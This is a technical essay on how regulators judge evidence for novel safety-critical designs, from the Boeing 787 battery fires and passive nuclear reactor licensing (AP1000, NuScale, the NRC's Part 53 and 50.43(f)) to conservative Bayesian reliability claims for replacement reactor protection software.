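The assumption that a failure would stay in one cell was a more serious error than the estimated rate. Even if cells had vented only once in 10 million hours, as estimated, fires would have exceeded the one-in-a-billion limit unless fewer than one venting in 100 led to a fire. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one cell failure in 100 spreads would require inducing 299 failures and seeing none spread. Boeing had one documented nail test, which a battery would pass half the time even if half of all its cell failures spread.

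The nail test also did not match conditions in the aircraft. GS Yuasa tested a preproduction battery at a normal flight temperature and left its case electrically ungrounded, although the case is grounded in the aircraft. After the fires, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions, and the NTSB reported the results.

| Who made the test | Temperature | Case connected to ground | Failure spread |
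|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| American investigators | 11–14°C | Yes | No |
| American investigators | 70°C | No | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese investigators | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

One test of each combination is too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding. The Japanese teams also connected the charger in their two grounded tests, which may have affected the results. But GS Yuasa had tested a cool battery with an ungrounded case, the mildest conditions in the table, and Boeing applied the result to every condition the battery might encounter.

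The 70°C in the table was the battery's maximum operating temperature. Boeing had carried this limit over from an older technology, the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. In the NTSB's tests, the lithium-ion cells began to generate their own heat at about 62°C. The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, objected that the NTSB's instrument could not reliably measure such slow heating, and put the threshold for a fully charged cell at 85°C. If the BEA was right, the limit may have been acceptable, but Boeing still needed evidence from lithium-ion cells to set it.

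Reviewers should have caught some of this. Boeing said it had followed draft FAA guidance, which asked manufacturers to state and justify their assumptions and to add a margin of safety where data were thin. Yet Boeing's assessment never stated its assumption that a failure would not spread. As a result, its battery specification did not cover what should happen if one cell went into thermal runaway, and nobody planned a certification test for it. Neither the FAA's engineers nor the Boeing employees authorized to act for the agency noticed the gap. The NTSB thought reviewers would probably have asked for more tests or a safer design if Boeing had stated the assumption clearly. That is plausible, although they might also have accepted the nail test as proof that a failure would not spread.

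Oversight of manufacturing had a similar weakness, because the FAA regarded the battery as a redundant system and so did not select GS Yuasa for an audit. When NTSB investigators visited the factory after the Boston fire, they saw welding that could scatter metal particles near open cells and a winding method that left wrinkles in the electrodes. The final inspection scans could miss both defects. An expert named Zuckerbrod, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB raps some knuckles with Boeing battery-fire report*, called GS Yuasa's cell assembly "a little bit high-risk". If defects varied from batch to batch, cells with a similar design and manufacturing process could still fail at different rates.

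### The replies from Boeing and the FAA

At an NTSB hearing in April 2013, a Boeing representative testified that the company had used state-of-the-art testing, and noted that no failure had spread in the formal abuse tests, the nail test or the 2009 venting. But none of the formal tests had driven a cell into thermal runaway, so they could not have shown whether a runaway would spread. That left the nail test and the 2009 venting as evidence, and the venting was an accident during a test designed for another purpose.

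The FAA and Boeing jointly reviewed the 787's design and manufacture. In March 2014 they reported that the aircraft was soundly designed and had met its intended safety level, though they recommended closer control of suppliers. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the record of the original battery, which vented twice in 52,000 hours against a limit of once in 10 million.

The Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigated the Takamatsu failure, recommended that the FAA review the failure rate estimated for certification and tell manufacturers to test equipment under simulated flight conditions. The NTSB wanted a test that forces one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it is on the aircraft and under the conditions likely to produce the worst result. It also asked the FAA to bring in independent experts early when certifying new technology.

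In August 2014 the FAA told the NTSB that it was helping to revise the industry's battery standard to include a runaway test. Meanwhile, it would set suitable tests for each new applicant, and it was checking whether batteries it had already approved needed more testing. The NTSB welcomed this but worried that a standard for the battery alone might overlook the effects of installing it in an aircraft. Grounding seemed to affect the results of the nail tests, which supports that concern.

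### A battery designed to fail safely

Investigators never found out what caused the short circuit in Boston, so Boeing could not rely on removing the cause. The BEA wanted the NTSB to state in its formal findings that the cause was unknown, and noted that nobody had found stray metal in the burned battery.

The FAA approved a redesign in April 2013, about three months after the grounding. Boeing narrowed the battery's voltage range, improved drainage and tightened manufacturing checks to make cell failures less likely. It put more insulation around the cells and added vents to the battery case to stop a failure from spreading. It also placed the battery inside a sealed steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft. The special conditions had not required this much protection.

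The enclosure let Boeing argue that a failed battery would not endanger the aircraft, instead of relying on a cell failing no more than once in 10 million hours. Engineers can test directly whether the enclosure protects the aircraft by making batteries fail, without waiting for millions of flight hours. They still have to choose test conditions that are realistic and severe.

DeSantis argues that the FAA should apply the principles behind long-flight approval to new technology such as lithium-ion batteries. More flying before approval would have been an unreliable way to find this problem. The 787's test aircraft flew about 6,000 hours, which, at the failure rate later seen in service, gave only about a 21% chance of a battery venting. The more useful principle is to test new technology separately, especially by deliberately causing failures.

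On 14 January 2014, a redesigned main battery failed on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport. Maintenance workers saw smoke outside the cockpit window. According to the NTSB's preliminary information, one cell had overheated and vented, and the enclosure had contained the fluid. One event cannot show how reliable the containment is. But a cell had vented again within a year of the redesign, despite changes meant to prevent it, so the aircraft's safety still depended on containing failures.

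## Passive nuclear reactors: scaled tests, analysis and prototypes

Like the redesigned 787 battery, a nuclear reactor needs protection against heat that nobody can switch off. After operators stop the chain reaction, radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at about 6% of full power at first, 1.5% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. In a large reactor, this heat can melt the fuel if nothing carries it away. Older reactors depend on pumps, most of which need electricity from the grid or diesel generators. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection, a tsunami disabled most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

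A passive safety system cools the fuel with gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure. Makers say this is safer because there are fewer parts to fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, encouraged this approach in a 2008 policy, quoted in its *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017). Under the policy, the NRC expects advanced reactors to have larger safety margins, or to use simplified, passive or other innovative means of protection, or both. The roadmap also acknowledges that designs cooled by something other than water have less operating experience and novel features that could complicate a review.

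### How water moves without a pump

The AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor that produces about 1,100 megawatts of electricity, shows how the parts work together. Suppose a pipe breaks and the reactor starts to lose cooling water.

1. Valves open below two tanks of cold water that stand higher than the reactor core. Cold water is denser than hot water, so it sinks into the reactor while hot water or steam takes its place at the top of the tanks.
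2. As the pressure in the reactor drops, compressed nitrogen pushes more water in from two other tanks.
3. More valves open in stages and let steam out, until the pressure in the reactor is close to that of the surrounding building.
4. Water from a much larger tank can now flow into the reactor under its own weight.
5. Steam condenses on the inside of the building's steel shell and runs back down. Water from a tank on the roof flows over the outside of the shell and carries the heat away.

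If no pipe has broken, hot water from the reactor circulates through a heat exchanger submerged in the large tank. Some valves need a battery, compressed air or a small explosive charge to open. Once they have opened, the system should run for 72 hours without pumps, outside power or help from the operators.

The doubt about passive cooling comes from how weak the driving force is. In a loop of height h, the pressure that pushes the water around is

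Δp = (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) × g × h,

where ρ is density and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a density difference of 100 kilograms per cubic metre and a height of 10 metres, the pressure is about 10 kilopascals, a tenth of atmospheric pressure. If a pocket of gas or a layer of warm water in the wrong place pushes back with 2 kilopascals, a fifth of the driving force is gone. A pump that supplies 800 kilopascals would lose only one part in 400.

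Natural circulation partly corrects itself. If the pipes resist the flow more than expected, the water moves more slowly, gets hotter and becomes lighter, which strengthens the force driving the flow. For a fixed amount of heat, the flow varies roughly as the cube root of 1/K, where K measures the resistance, so doubling the resistance reduces the flow by only about 21%. Engineers worry more about effects that directly oppose or block the flow. They also worry about valves that stick slightly, because the pressure from a few metres of water might not force them open as a pump would.

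An assessor therefore has to consider two kinds of failure. A part may break, or every part may work while the water moves too slowly. Records from older plants help assess the first kind but contain little about the second.

### What the American rule accepts as evidence

The NRC's main rule on such designs is section 50.43(e), in *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The NRC adopted nearly the same requirements in 1989, in time for the first large passive design, and moved them to this section in 2007. The rule applies to reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, and to any that rely on simplified, inherent, passive or other innovative means of safety.

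An applicant has two routes. The first has three requirements, and the applicant must meet all of them.

The applicant must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature through analysis, appropriate tests, experience or a combination of these. By itself, this requirement would allow the applicant to support a new feature with calculations alone.

The application must also show, using any of the same kinds of evidence, that the features' effects on one another are acceptable. In the AP1000, the cold-water tanks and the nitrogen-driven tanks feed the reactor through shared pipes. Strong flow from the nitrogen-driven tanks can temporarily hold back flow from the cold-water tanks, which testing each tank separately would not reveal.

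The third requirement is that there be enough data on the safety features to check the computer models used in the safety analysis. The data must cover a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including conditions in an equilibrium core, which is the mix of fresh and older fuel that a reactor settles into after several refuellings. The first requirement lets an applicant rely heavily on calculation, but the third means that the models used must have been compared with measurements.

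The second route is to build a prototype plant and test it over the same range of conditions. The NRC may then add requirements for the prototype's site, safety features and operation, to protect the public and the staff if a test goes wrong. This resembles a conditional approval, because the extra safeguards make up for missing evidence that only testing the prototype can supply.

A prototype can provide direct evidence. In April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, a small sodium-cooled reactor run for the Department of Energy in Idaho, turned off the main pumps at full power after disabling the automatic shutdown. The core heated up and expanded, the chain reaction died away, and natural circulation removed the remaining heat without damage. They repeated the test the same day, this time cutting off the normal route for removing heat. The tests showed more about that reactor than any scale model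 could have. But engineers cannot safely put a prototype through every accident, and before a test of one small reactor can support a larger one, they must show that the results apply to it.

In *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose standards many countries draw on for their own rules, prefers equipment already proven in equivalent uses. For an unproven feature, the IAEA asks for supporting research, performance tests with specific pass criteria, or a study of experience from other relevant uses. It also requires as much testing as is practicable before the feature enters service, and monitoring afterwards to check that the plant behaves as expected.

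The IAEA's list does not include analysis as a separate form of evidence. The IAEA's requirement for new features also includes monitoring, whereas section 50.43(e) applies only up to approval and leaves later checks to other NRC rules. The American rule is more explicit, however, about data for checking computer models, which matters a great deal when the whole plant is too large to test.

### Three models of the AP600

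Westinghouse applied in 1992 for certification of the AP600, a 600-megawatt design with the passive features described above. The company followed the first route, and nobody built a prototype. The main evidence about the whole cooling system came from three scaled facilities that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

| Facility | Height compared with the AP600 | Pressure | Volume compared with the AP600 |
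|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon State University, United States | One quarter | Reduced | 1/192 |
| SPES-2, Italy | Full | Full | 1/395 |
| ROSA, Japan | Full | Full | About 1/30 |

Westinghouse sponsored the tests in Italy and its own series in Oregon. The NRC paid for the work in Japan and for further tests in Oregon, so it did not depend entirely on the applicant's choice of experiments. Westinghouse and others also tested individual features, including the steam-release valves and the cooling of the steel shell, some at or near full size.

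Shrinking a reactor changes how fast things happen. Water driven by gravity moves at a speed proportional to the square root of the height, so in the quarter-height facility it moves half as fast. It has a quarter of the distance to cover, so each event takes

(1/4) / (1/2) = 1/2

of the time it would take in the plant. The volume is 1/192 of the original, but the heaters have only half as long to warm the water, so they must supply 1/96 of the plant's heat, not 1/192. With these settings, an hour in the Oregon facility stands for two hours in the AP600.

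The Italian facility avoided this change of speed by keeping the full height, but this made it extremely thin. Its volume was 1/395 of the plant's, so its pipes and vessels were on average about 1/20 as wide. Each litre of water touched about 20 times as much metal as in the plant, and metal stores heat and leaks it to the room. In the Japanese facility, each litre touched between five and six times as much. The Oregon facility had better proportions but could not reach the high pressure at which an accident would begin.

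Each of these facilities distorts something, so engineers can't just multiply its results up to full size. Instead, they work out which physical effects control each stage of an accident and express each effect as a ratio without units, such as the push from gravity divided by the resistance of the pipes. If the ratio is about the same in the facility and the plant, the effect should play a similar part in both. They then check whether a computer model can reproduce the tests in all the facilities, and use the same model to predict how the full-size plant will behave.

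This argument for applying evidence to a new design is more careful than GS Yuasa's for the 787 battery, because the engineers had to state which effects they expected to carry over and check them at more than one scale. A model that matches results from both a short, wide facility and a tall, thin one is less likely to be right by accident. But all three facilities were far smaller than a reactor, so the tests could miss an effect that appears only in very large pipes or tanks.

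The tests also revealed behaviour that a simple description of the system would not suggest. In some of the Oregon tests, a partly empty cold-water tank refilled because steam condensing inside it drew water back from the reactor system. Modellers had to account for such effects before anyone could trust their predictions of when the next set of valves would open.

### Carrying the evidence over to a larger reactor

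The NRC certified the AP600 in December 1999, but no utility bought one, largely because a bigger reactor was expected to produce cheaper electricity. Westinghouse enlarged the design into the AP1000 and applied for certification in 2002. The AP1000's core would produce about three-quarters more heat than the AP600's, in a plant with much the same layout but some larger tanks and pipes.

The AP600 was now a reference system, though an unusual one, because it had been approved and extensively tested but had no operating experience. Westinghouse argued that most of the tests still applied because the important ratios remained within the range the facilities had covered.

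The NRC staff mostly agreed. The main exception concerned steam leaving the reactor through the last set of valves. A more powerful core makes more steam, which moves faster and can carry out more of the liquid water that would otherwise cool the fuel. The AP600 data were not enough to determine how much water would be lost, so new analysis and tests were needed, including work at the Oregon facility after engineers had modified it to represent the AP1000. The NRC certified the design in 2006 and approved an amended version in 2011.

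The staff credited each feature separately, which seems right because a general claim that the AP1000 resembled the AP600, though true, would have obscured the effect that changed most.

### The pumps that remain

Both designs still have ordinary pumps and diesel generators. In many situations operators would use these first and keep the passive systems in reserve. Westinghouse did not classify the active equipment as safety-related, so it did not have to meet the strictest standards of manufacture, testing and earthquake protection. Much of the saving in a passive plant comes from this change.

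A plant hardly needs its active systems, such as pumps, if its passive systems perform as claimed. In a 1994 policy paper, the NRC staff argued that the remaining uncertainty about passive systems made active ones more valuable as a backup. This was a problem for the NRC because nobody is required to maintain the pumps to the standard of safety equipment.

The NRC created a middle category between safety and non-safety equipment. Westinghouse had to repeat its risk calculation with the non-safety equipment left out, and check whether the plant still met the goals of core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million. It also had to identify non-safety equipment that other rules depended on, that the plant would need after the first 72 hours, or that could interfere with the passive systems. Equipment that mattered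 for any of these reasons received extra requirements, such as limits on how long it should be out of service, without becoming full safety equipment.

Westinghouse also had to show that adequate cooling did not depend on optimistic assumptions about flow. It ran accident calculations with less favourable values to see whether the fuel would stay covered when fewer tanks or valves worked. The regulator in effect gave the passive systems enough credit to approve the plant, but not enough to disregard the pumps. This partial credit is a more flexible version of the British cap on credit for safety software.

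### Tests left to the first plants, and what operation has shown

The NRC allowed some questions to be answered by tests at real reactors. It accepted that some tests were needed only at the first AP1000, because identical plants should behave alike. These included tests of natural circulation through the reactor and of the submerged heat exchanger's heating of the large water tank. Other tests applied to the first three plants, including tests of hot water circulating through the cold-water tanks and of steam release through the first stages of valves.

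The first AP1000s to start were in China, where Sanmen 1 began commercial operation in September 2018 and three more units followed within four months. Two units at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024. The NRC allowed Vogtle's owner to rely on some of the Chinese test results instead of repeating the tests. This was sounder than most attempts to apply one country's experience in another, because the plants were nearly identical and the tests had measured the features in question.

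Utilities have shown that they can run the design, and start-up tests have confirmed parts of the passive cooling at full size. The reactors have also had ordinary mechanical trouble, such as a faulty coolant pump that kept Sanmen 2 out of service for much of 2019. That pump circulates water through the reactor in normal operation, and its failure was unrelated to the passive systems.

By late 2026 the six reactors had accumulated about 38 years of commercial service between them. None is known to have had a major pipe break, so no accident has put the whole sequence of passive cooling to use. Even if every one of those years counts as a success, the 3/p rule gives a 95% upper bound of

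3 / 38 ≈ 0.08 core-damage accidents per reactor per year.

Westinghouse estimated the actual rate at about 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. Supporting that estimate with operating experience alone would take 6 million reactor-years without a failure. The estimate still rests almost entirely on tests and analysis, as it did at certification.

Further testing led to one correction before any AP1000 had started operating. The submerged heat exchanger eventually boils the water in the large tank, and the design depends on the steam condensing on the steel shell and running through gutters back to the tank. Westinghouse found that more of this water would drip off or miss the gutters than it had assumed, so the tank would run low sooner than the certified analysis had shown. That analysis had not properly allowed for the brackets, beams and other obstacles on a real wall, although the physics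 of condensation was well understood. The company added gutters and drainpipes, and the NRC reviewed the changes in later licensing.

### A question left open in NuScale's certification

The small reactor designed by NuScale, an American company, relies on natural circulation even in normal operation and has no main coolant pumps. Late in the NRC's review, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, drew attention to a problem with boron, which is dissolved in the water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. During some accidents, water would boil off and leave its boron behind, then condense and collect outside the core. If enough of this water flowed back in, the chain reaction could restart. NuScale added holes to the design in 2020 to let the water mix.

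The NRC certified the 50-megawatt version in January 2023 but left a question about its steam generators unresolved. Water boils inside their long coiled tubes, and the flow can surge back and forth as the water's density changes. NuScale had not shown to the NRC's satisfaction that it could predict these surges and that the tubes would withstand them. The certification therefore excluded this issue and two narrower ones, on shielding and a possible leak path, which anyone applying to build the plant would have to resolve. By withholding credit for the steam generator claim, the NRC could approve the rest of the design. This exposed nobody to risk, because a certification does not by itself allow anyone to build or run a reactor.

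### Part 53: a newer set of rules

Since 29 April 2026, applicants have been able to choose a different framework, Part 53. *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as optional and open to a wider range of technologies. Part 53's evidence requirement is similar to the older one. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) requires applicants to demonstrate that each design feature meets its performance criteria through analysis, appropriate tests, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination of these. Applicants must also consider interactions across the plant and the full range of conditions over its lifetime. Part 53 lists prototype testing alongside the other forms of evidence, while section 50.43(e) treats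 it as a separate route.

Part 53 also generalizes the approach taken with the AP600's pumps. It has a category for equipment that is not safety-related but is still significant for safety, because it either reduces an important risk or provides another layer of defence that the plant needs. Designers must provide such layers to compensate for uncertainties, including gaps in knowledge and modelling. For events other than the standard design accidents, the safety analysis may not rely exclusively on a single engineered feature, human action or administrative control, "no matter how robust" it is.

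*Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would cause an accident, mostly supplements the older rules but is central to Part 53. Applicants also propose their own measures of overall risk and targets for them. Analysts can use counts of past failures for pumps and valves, but for a weak flow of water they usually have to run a computer model many times with different assumptions and count how often the cooling falls short. The resulting probability is only as good as the model and the range of assumptions, so giving risk calculations a larger role makes the data behind the model more important.

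The NRC's draft rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plant owners change some methods of analysis without the prior review they need now, provided they had an acceptable program for validating models and measuring their uncertainty. This could speed up useful corrections, but the regulator would review the program in general and might never examine a particular change to a model.

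### A route for reactors that other departments have tested

The proposal is part of a wider overhaul that President Trump ordered on 23 May 2025 in Executive Order 14300. The order calls for a faster path for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, has tested and that have been shown to work safely. Both departments can authorize certain reactors of their own without an NRC licence. Under the order, the NRC is to concentrate on new risks from commercial use and not revisit risks the departments have already addressed.

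In April 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a third option within section 50.43(e), which would let an applicant show that a design's safety functions work by referring to an earlier authorization together with successful testing. As worded, the new option might replace the existing evidence requirements instead of helping an applicant meet them.

The final rule, which the NRC released on 22 October 2026, puts the option in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f). An applicant may use information from the earlier authorization for the demonstration that section 50.43(e) requires. The applicant must explain how that information satisfies the NRC's rules and address any change in the design, its functions, its hazards, its site or the assumptions behind the earlier review. The NRC made a matching change to Part 53. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register.

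According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, the NRC received 136 separate comments and responded partly by clarifying that applicants must still meet every applicable requirement. The NRC then issued voluntary guidance on 23 November. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes the guidance as a map of NRC requirements in selected areas, meant to help developers plan their work for the Energy or Defense Department so that the NRC can use it later.

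In principle, these designs get a faster review, because the NRC expects to avoid repeating technical reviews where earlier ones covered the same issues. But when it proposed the rule, the NRC could not usefully estimate the savings, because they depend on how well the earlier work applies and how much the commercial design differs from the one already reviewed. There is no record yet of how much time an applicant saves.

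Developers may soon test the pathway that the NRC is considering for reactors authorized by the Energy Department or the Pentagon. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC considers DOE- and Pentagon-authorized reactor pathway* (2026) gives 4 July 2026 as the completion date for the Energy Department's reactor pilot program, and the Army awarded contracts in August for very small reactors at military bases. In April, the NRC (2026) proposed a separate framework for such reactors, which would include a similar provision on earlier authorizations.

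### How much is a government demonstration worth?

The first argument for crediting another department's tests is that repeating them would be wasteful. Jeremy Bowen, who directs the NRC's office for advanced reactors, said in an NRC announcement that once another department has thoroughly tested a design, "we're going to build on that work, not repeat it". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional process slow and expensive.

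There is also a technical case for considering evidence from a working reactor. It reveals interactions that separate tests can miss, as the experiments at EBR-II showed. A company that plans to sell a very small reactor at the same size as its demonstration unit also avoids most of the scaling problem that Westinghouse faced. Section 50.43(e) has always allowed experience and tests, so refusing to consider such evidence would make little sense.

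Opponents worry about how the departments reached their decisions. FedScoop lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies from Oregon and New York among them. Commenters pointed out that the departments may accept different levels of risk and use different containment standards, and that some of the data may be classified. Camacho (2025), in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*, had already reported in November that scientists and former regulators had warned that the plan could endanger public health.

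Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), two groups that campaign against nuclear power, objected that the proposal conflicted with several laws, including the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which split the Atomic Energy Commission so that the body licensing civilian reactors would no longer also promote them. The NRC replied to such concerns in the final rule that it was not handing any of its functions to another agency and would still review each application independently. That answers the legal concern better than the practical one, which is that a formally independent reviewer can still look less closely at a question someone else has already settled.

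The test data and the authorization deserve different amounts of credit. Temperature and flow measurements from a real reactor are useful whoever collected them, if the conditions match those of the commercial plant. An authorization shows that a department accepted the risk of one reactor, perhaps on a remote site with trained staff and few people nearby. It is much weaker evidence that twenty such reactors would be acceptable next to factories or towns.

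A single demonstration reactor also cannot establish a low accident rate, and how well it tests cooling depends on how it was run. A reactor that has operated only briefly at low power has built up little radioactive material, so it produces little heat after shutdown and barely tests a passive system designed to remove that heat.

The duty to explain changed assumptions is therefore the most important condition in the new rule, but it works only if the earlier reviewers wrote their assumptions down, as Boeing failed to do in its assessment of the 787 battery. Guidance from December 2025 lets NRC staff observe the other departments' safety reviews, ask questions and offer comments, according to E&E News' *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*. This can reduce the risk from unrecorded assumptions, because staff who were present will know more about what the departments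 took for granted.

Reviewers need time and knowledge to ask good questions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most senior and experienced people, and FedScoop reports that the White House's next budget would remove nearly 200 more positions. In November the NRC also narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The committee's questions about boron had led NuScale to change its reactor.

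## A replacement reactor protection system believed to be better than the old one

Owners of existing reactors also install new designs, one piece of equipment at a time. Every nuclear plant has a protection system that shuts the reactor down if readings such as temperature or pressure pass a set limit. Many older plants used analogue electronics for this. *Reliability estimation of safety-critical software-based systems using Bayesian networks* (Helminen, 2001) described the growing pressure on plants to replace ageing analogue equipment with software. Owners later have to replace that software too.

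The replacement does the same job at the same plant, so the old system is an unusually good reference system. But protection systems seldom have to act. One that shuts a reactor down twice a year meets only 60 real demands in thirty years. Even if it never fails, those demands support a 95% upper bound of only about one failure in 20 demands, by the 3/p rule. Most of the evidence about both systems must therefore come from simulated demands and from analysis of the design.

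### Less credit for software at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a British reactor that began generating electricity in 1995, has a primary protection system that runs on software and a secondary one that is hardwired. Salako and Zhao give the reliability targets as no more than one failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. The software target was ten times less demanding than the British limit on credit for safety-critical software, which is one failure in 10,000 demands. Both figures are targets and may differ from what the builders first claimed or what the regulator finally accepted.

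Lowering the target from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the testing needed for 99% confidence from 46,050 failure-free demands to 4,603.

Since the two systems may fail on the same demands, a regulator cannot simply multiply their targets to get one joint failure in 10 million demands. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) describes a pair for which multiplication is easier to justify, where one system is complex and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults. The pair's probability of failure is then no more than the complex system's probability of failure times the probability that the simple system has a fault. If these are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the pair's probability of failure on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000, even if a faulty simple system would fail every time the complex one does.

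### Why a similar record may not count

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It allows a maker to argue that a product is proven in use, meaning that past service, under stated conditions of similarity, shows it to be dependable enough. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, the standard accepts such experience only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use. Experience with an old protection system therefore doesn't count for its replacement, which is by definition a different system. The restriction is statistically sound, because a failure-free record supports a prediction only if the system stays the same and the record represents its future use.

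Salako and colleagues think critics can fairly call the rule too strict. Small changes rarely ruin a system, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. Ignoring it does the most harm when the reliability target is too high to demonstrate by direct testing alone. It is hard to say how much less relevant the record has become. Salako and colleagues express this through the assessor's "confidence in improvement", which is the probability the assessor gives to the new system being no worse than the old one.

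### The worst case before testing

Littlewood and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference to work out what follows from believing that the new system is better than the old one. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing (the prior distribution) and updates these probabilities with the test results. With two systems, the assessor would need a probability for every combination of their failure rates, which hardly anyone could justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then covers every prior distribution consistent with those beliefs and gives the worst result.

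The assessor needs three numbers:

- pA is an upper bound on the old system's probability of failure on demand.
- a is the assessor's doubt about that bound, so the bound holds with probability 1 − a.
- c is the confidence in improvement.

The chance that the old system meets its bound and the new one is also no worse is at least c − a, because the doubt about the old system can take away at most a from c. In that case the new system's probability of failure is no more than pA. Otherwise, the stated beliefs do not rule out a new system that fails every time, with a probability of failure of 1. When c is greater than a, the worst-case expected probability of failure is therefore

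(c − a) × pA + [1 − (c − a)] × 1 = 1 − (c − a)(1 − pA).

If c is no greater than a, the worst case is 1.

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Then pA = 0.001, a = 0.01 and c = 0.9, and the result is

1 − 0.89 × 0.999 = 0.11089.

The worst-case probability of failure on demand is about 0.111, which averages an 89% chance that the new system fails once in 1,000 demands and an 11% chance that it fails on every demand. Most of this comes from the assessor's 10% doubt that the new system is an improvement. Removing that doubt would reduce the worst case to about 0.011, while removing the doubt about the old system's bound would reduce it only to about 0.101.

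### What testing adds, and where it stops helping

A system that always fails would fail its first test, so even a few successes lower the worst-case average probability of failure per demand. It is 0.00513 after ten failure-free demands and 0.00104 after 1,000. At that point, the possibility that raises the average most is a system that fails about once in 500 demands, because a much worse one would probably have failed during the test and a much better one would hardly affect it.

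This improvement depends on the credit given to the old system. If the assessor stated no beliefs, the worst case would stay at 1 however many tests the new system passed, because even a terrible system has a tiny chance of passing them.

After 1,000 successes, however, further testing barely helps. Ten thousand failure-free demands bring the result to 0.00100, and no number of them can take it below 0.001. The assessor said only that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse. Both statements are true if each system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands. Because the assessor gave no probability to a lower rate, testing can rule out worse systems but cannot make a lower rate probable.

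The result becomes hard to believe after many demands without a failure. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 10,000 in a row. Littlewood and colleagues themselves describe this as "an unhelpfully bullish way to be cautious".

The floor works like the British cap on credit for software, except that the old system's record sets the level. The floor is acceptable for a plant that needs no better than one failure in 1,000 demands, but a plant that needs a more reliable replacement has to find stronger evidence about the old system.

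### A chance that the old system has no faults

One way to remove the floor is to justify some probability that the old system is fault-free, meaning it will never fail. Suppose this probability is 50% and c is still 0.9. The 10% doubt about the improvement can reduce that probability by at most 10 percentage points, so there is at least a 40% chance that both systems are fault-free. A fault-free system always passes, so each further success makes this more likely.

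| Failure-free demands on the new system | Worst-case expected probability of failure | The same, with a 50% chance that the old system is fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00513 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

In the right-hand column, ten times more testing now gives a result about ten times better. This happens only if the chance that the old system is fault-free exceeds the doubt about the improvement. With c = 0.9, that doubt is 10%, so a 5% chance that the old system is fault-free would make no difference to the floor, because in the worst case the new system is worse whenever the old one is fault-free.

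Zhao and colleagues argue that, for a very simple program, a claim that the software has no faults can be easier to defend than a claim that it fails once in a million demands, though it may sound more extravagant. Their reason is that engineers can check whether a simple design is right, whereas anyone who claims a tiny failure rate concedes that there is probably a fault and must then convince people that it hardly ever causes a failure. The 50% in the example is only an illustration, and Littlewood and colleagues regard the best way to estimate such a probability as an open question.

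An assessor who cannot defend a claim of perfection may still be able to give a probability distribution for the old system's failure rate. In one example, this distribution has a mean of about 0.001 but includes much lower values. With c = 0.9, the floor drops to about 0.0001, and there is only a 10% chance that the old system's failure rate is lower than that. With c = 0.99, the floor drops to about 0.00001.

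Using the old system's record this cautiously does not always reduce the amount of testing needed. In a similar example with c = 0.9, 100,000 successes supported an expected failure probability of 0.000114. A classical test that ignored the old system would need only about 40,000 successes to support that figure as a 99% upper bound. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is an average and the second is a bound.

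### Why the old system's failure rates are an optimistic starting point

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the old system's range of failure rates as the prior for the new one, then update it with the new system's tests. Littlewood and colleagues found that this shortcut is optimistic, even though it gives no credit for the improvement.

Suppose, for example, that the old system's probability of failure on demand is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The new system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. A system with a failure probability of 0.01 would almost never do that, so the shortcut gives an expected probability of failure of almost exactly 0.0001.

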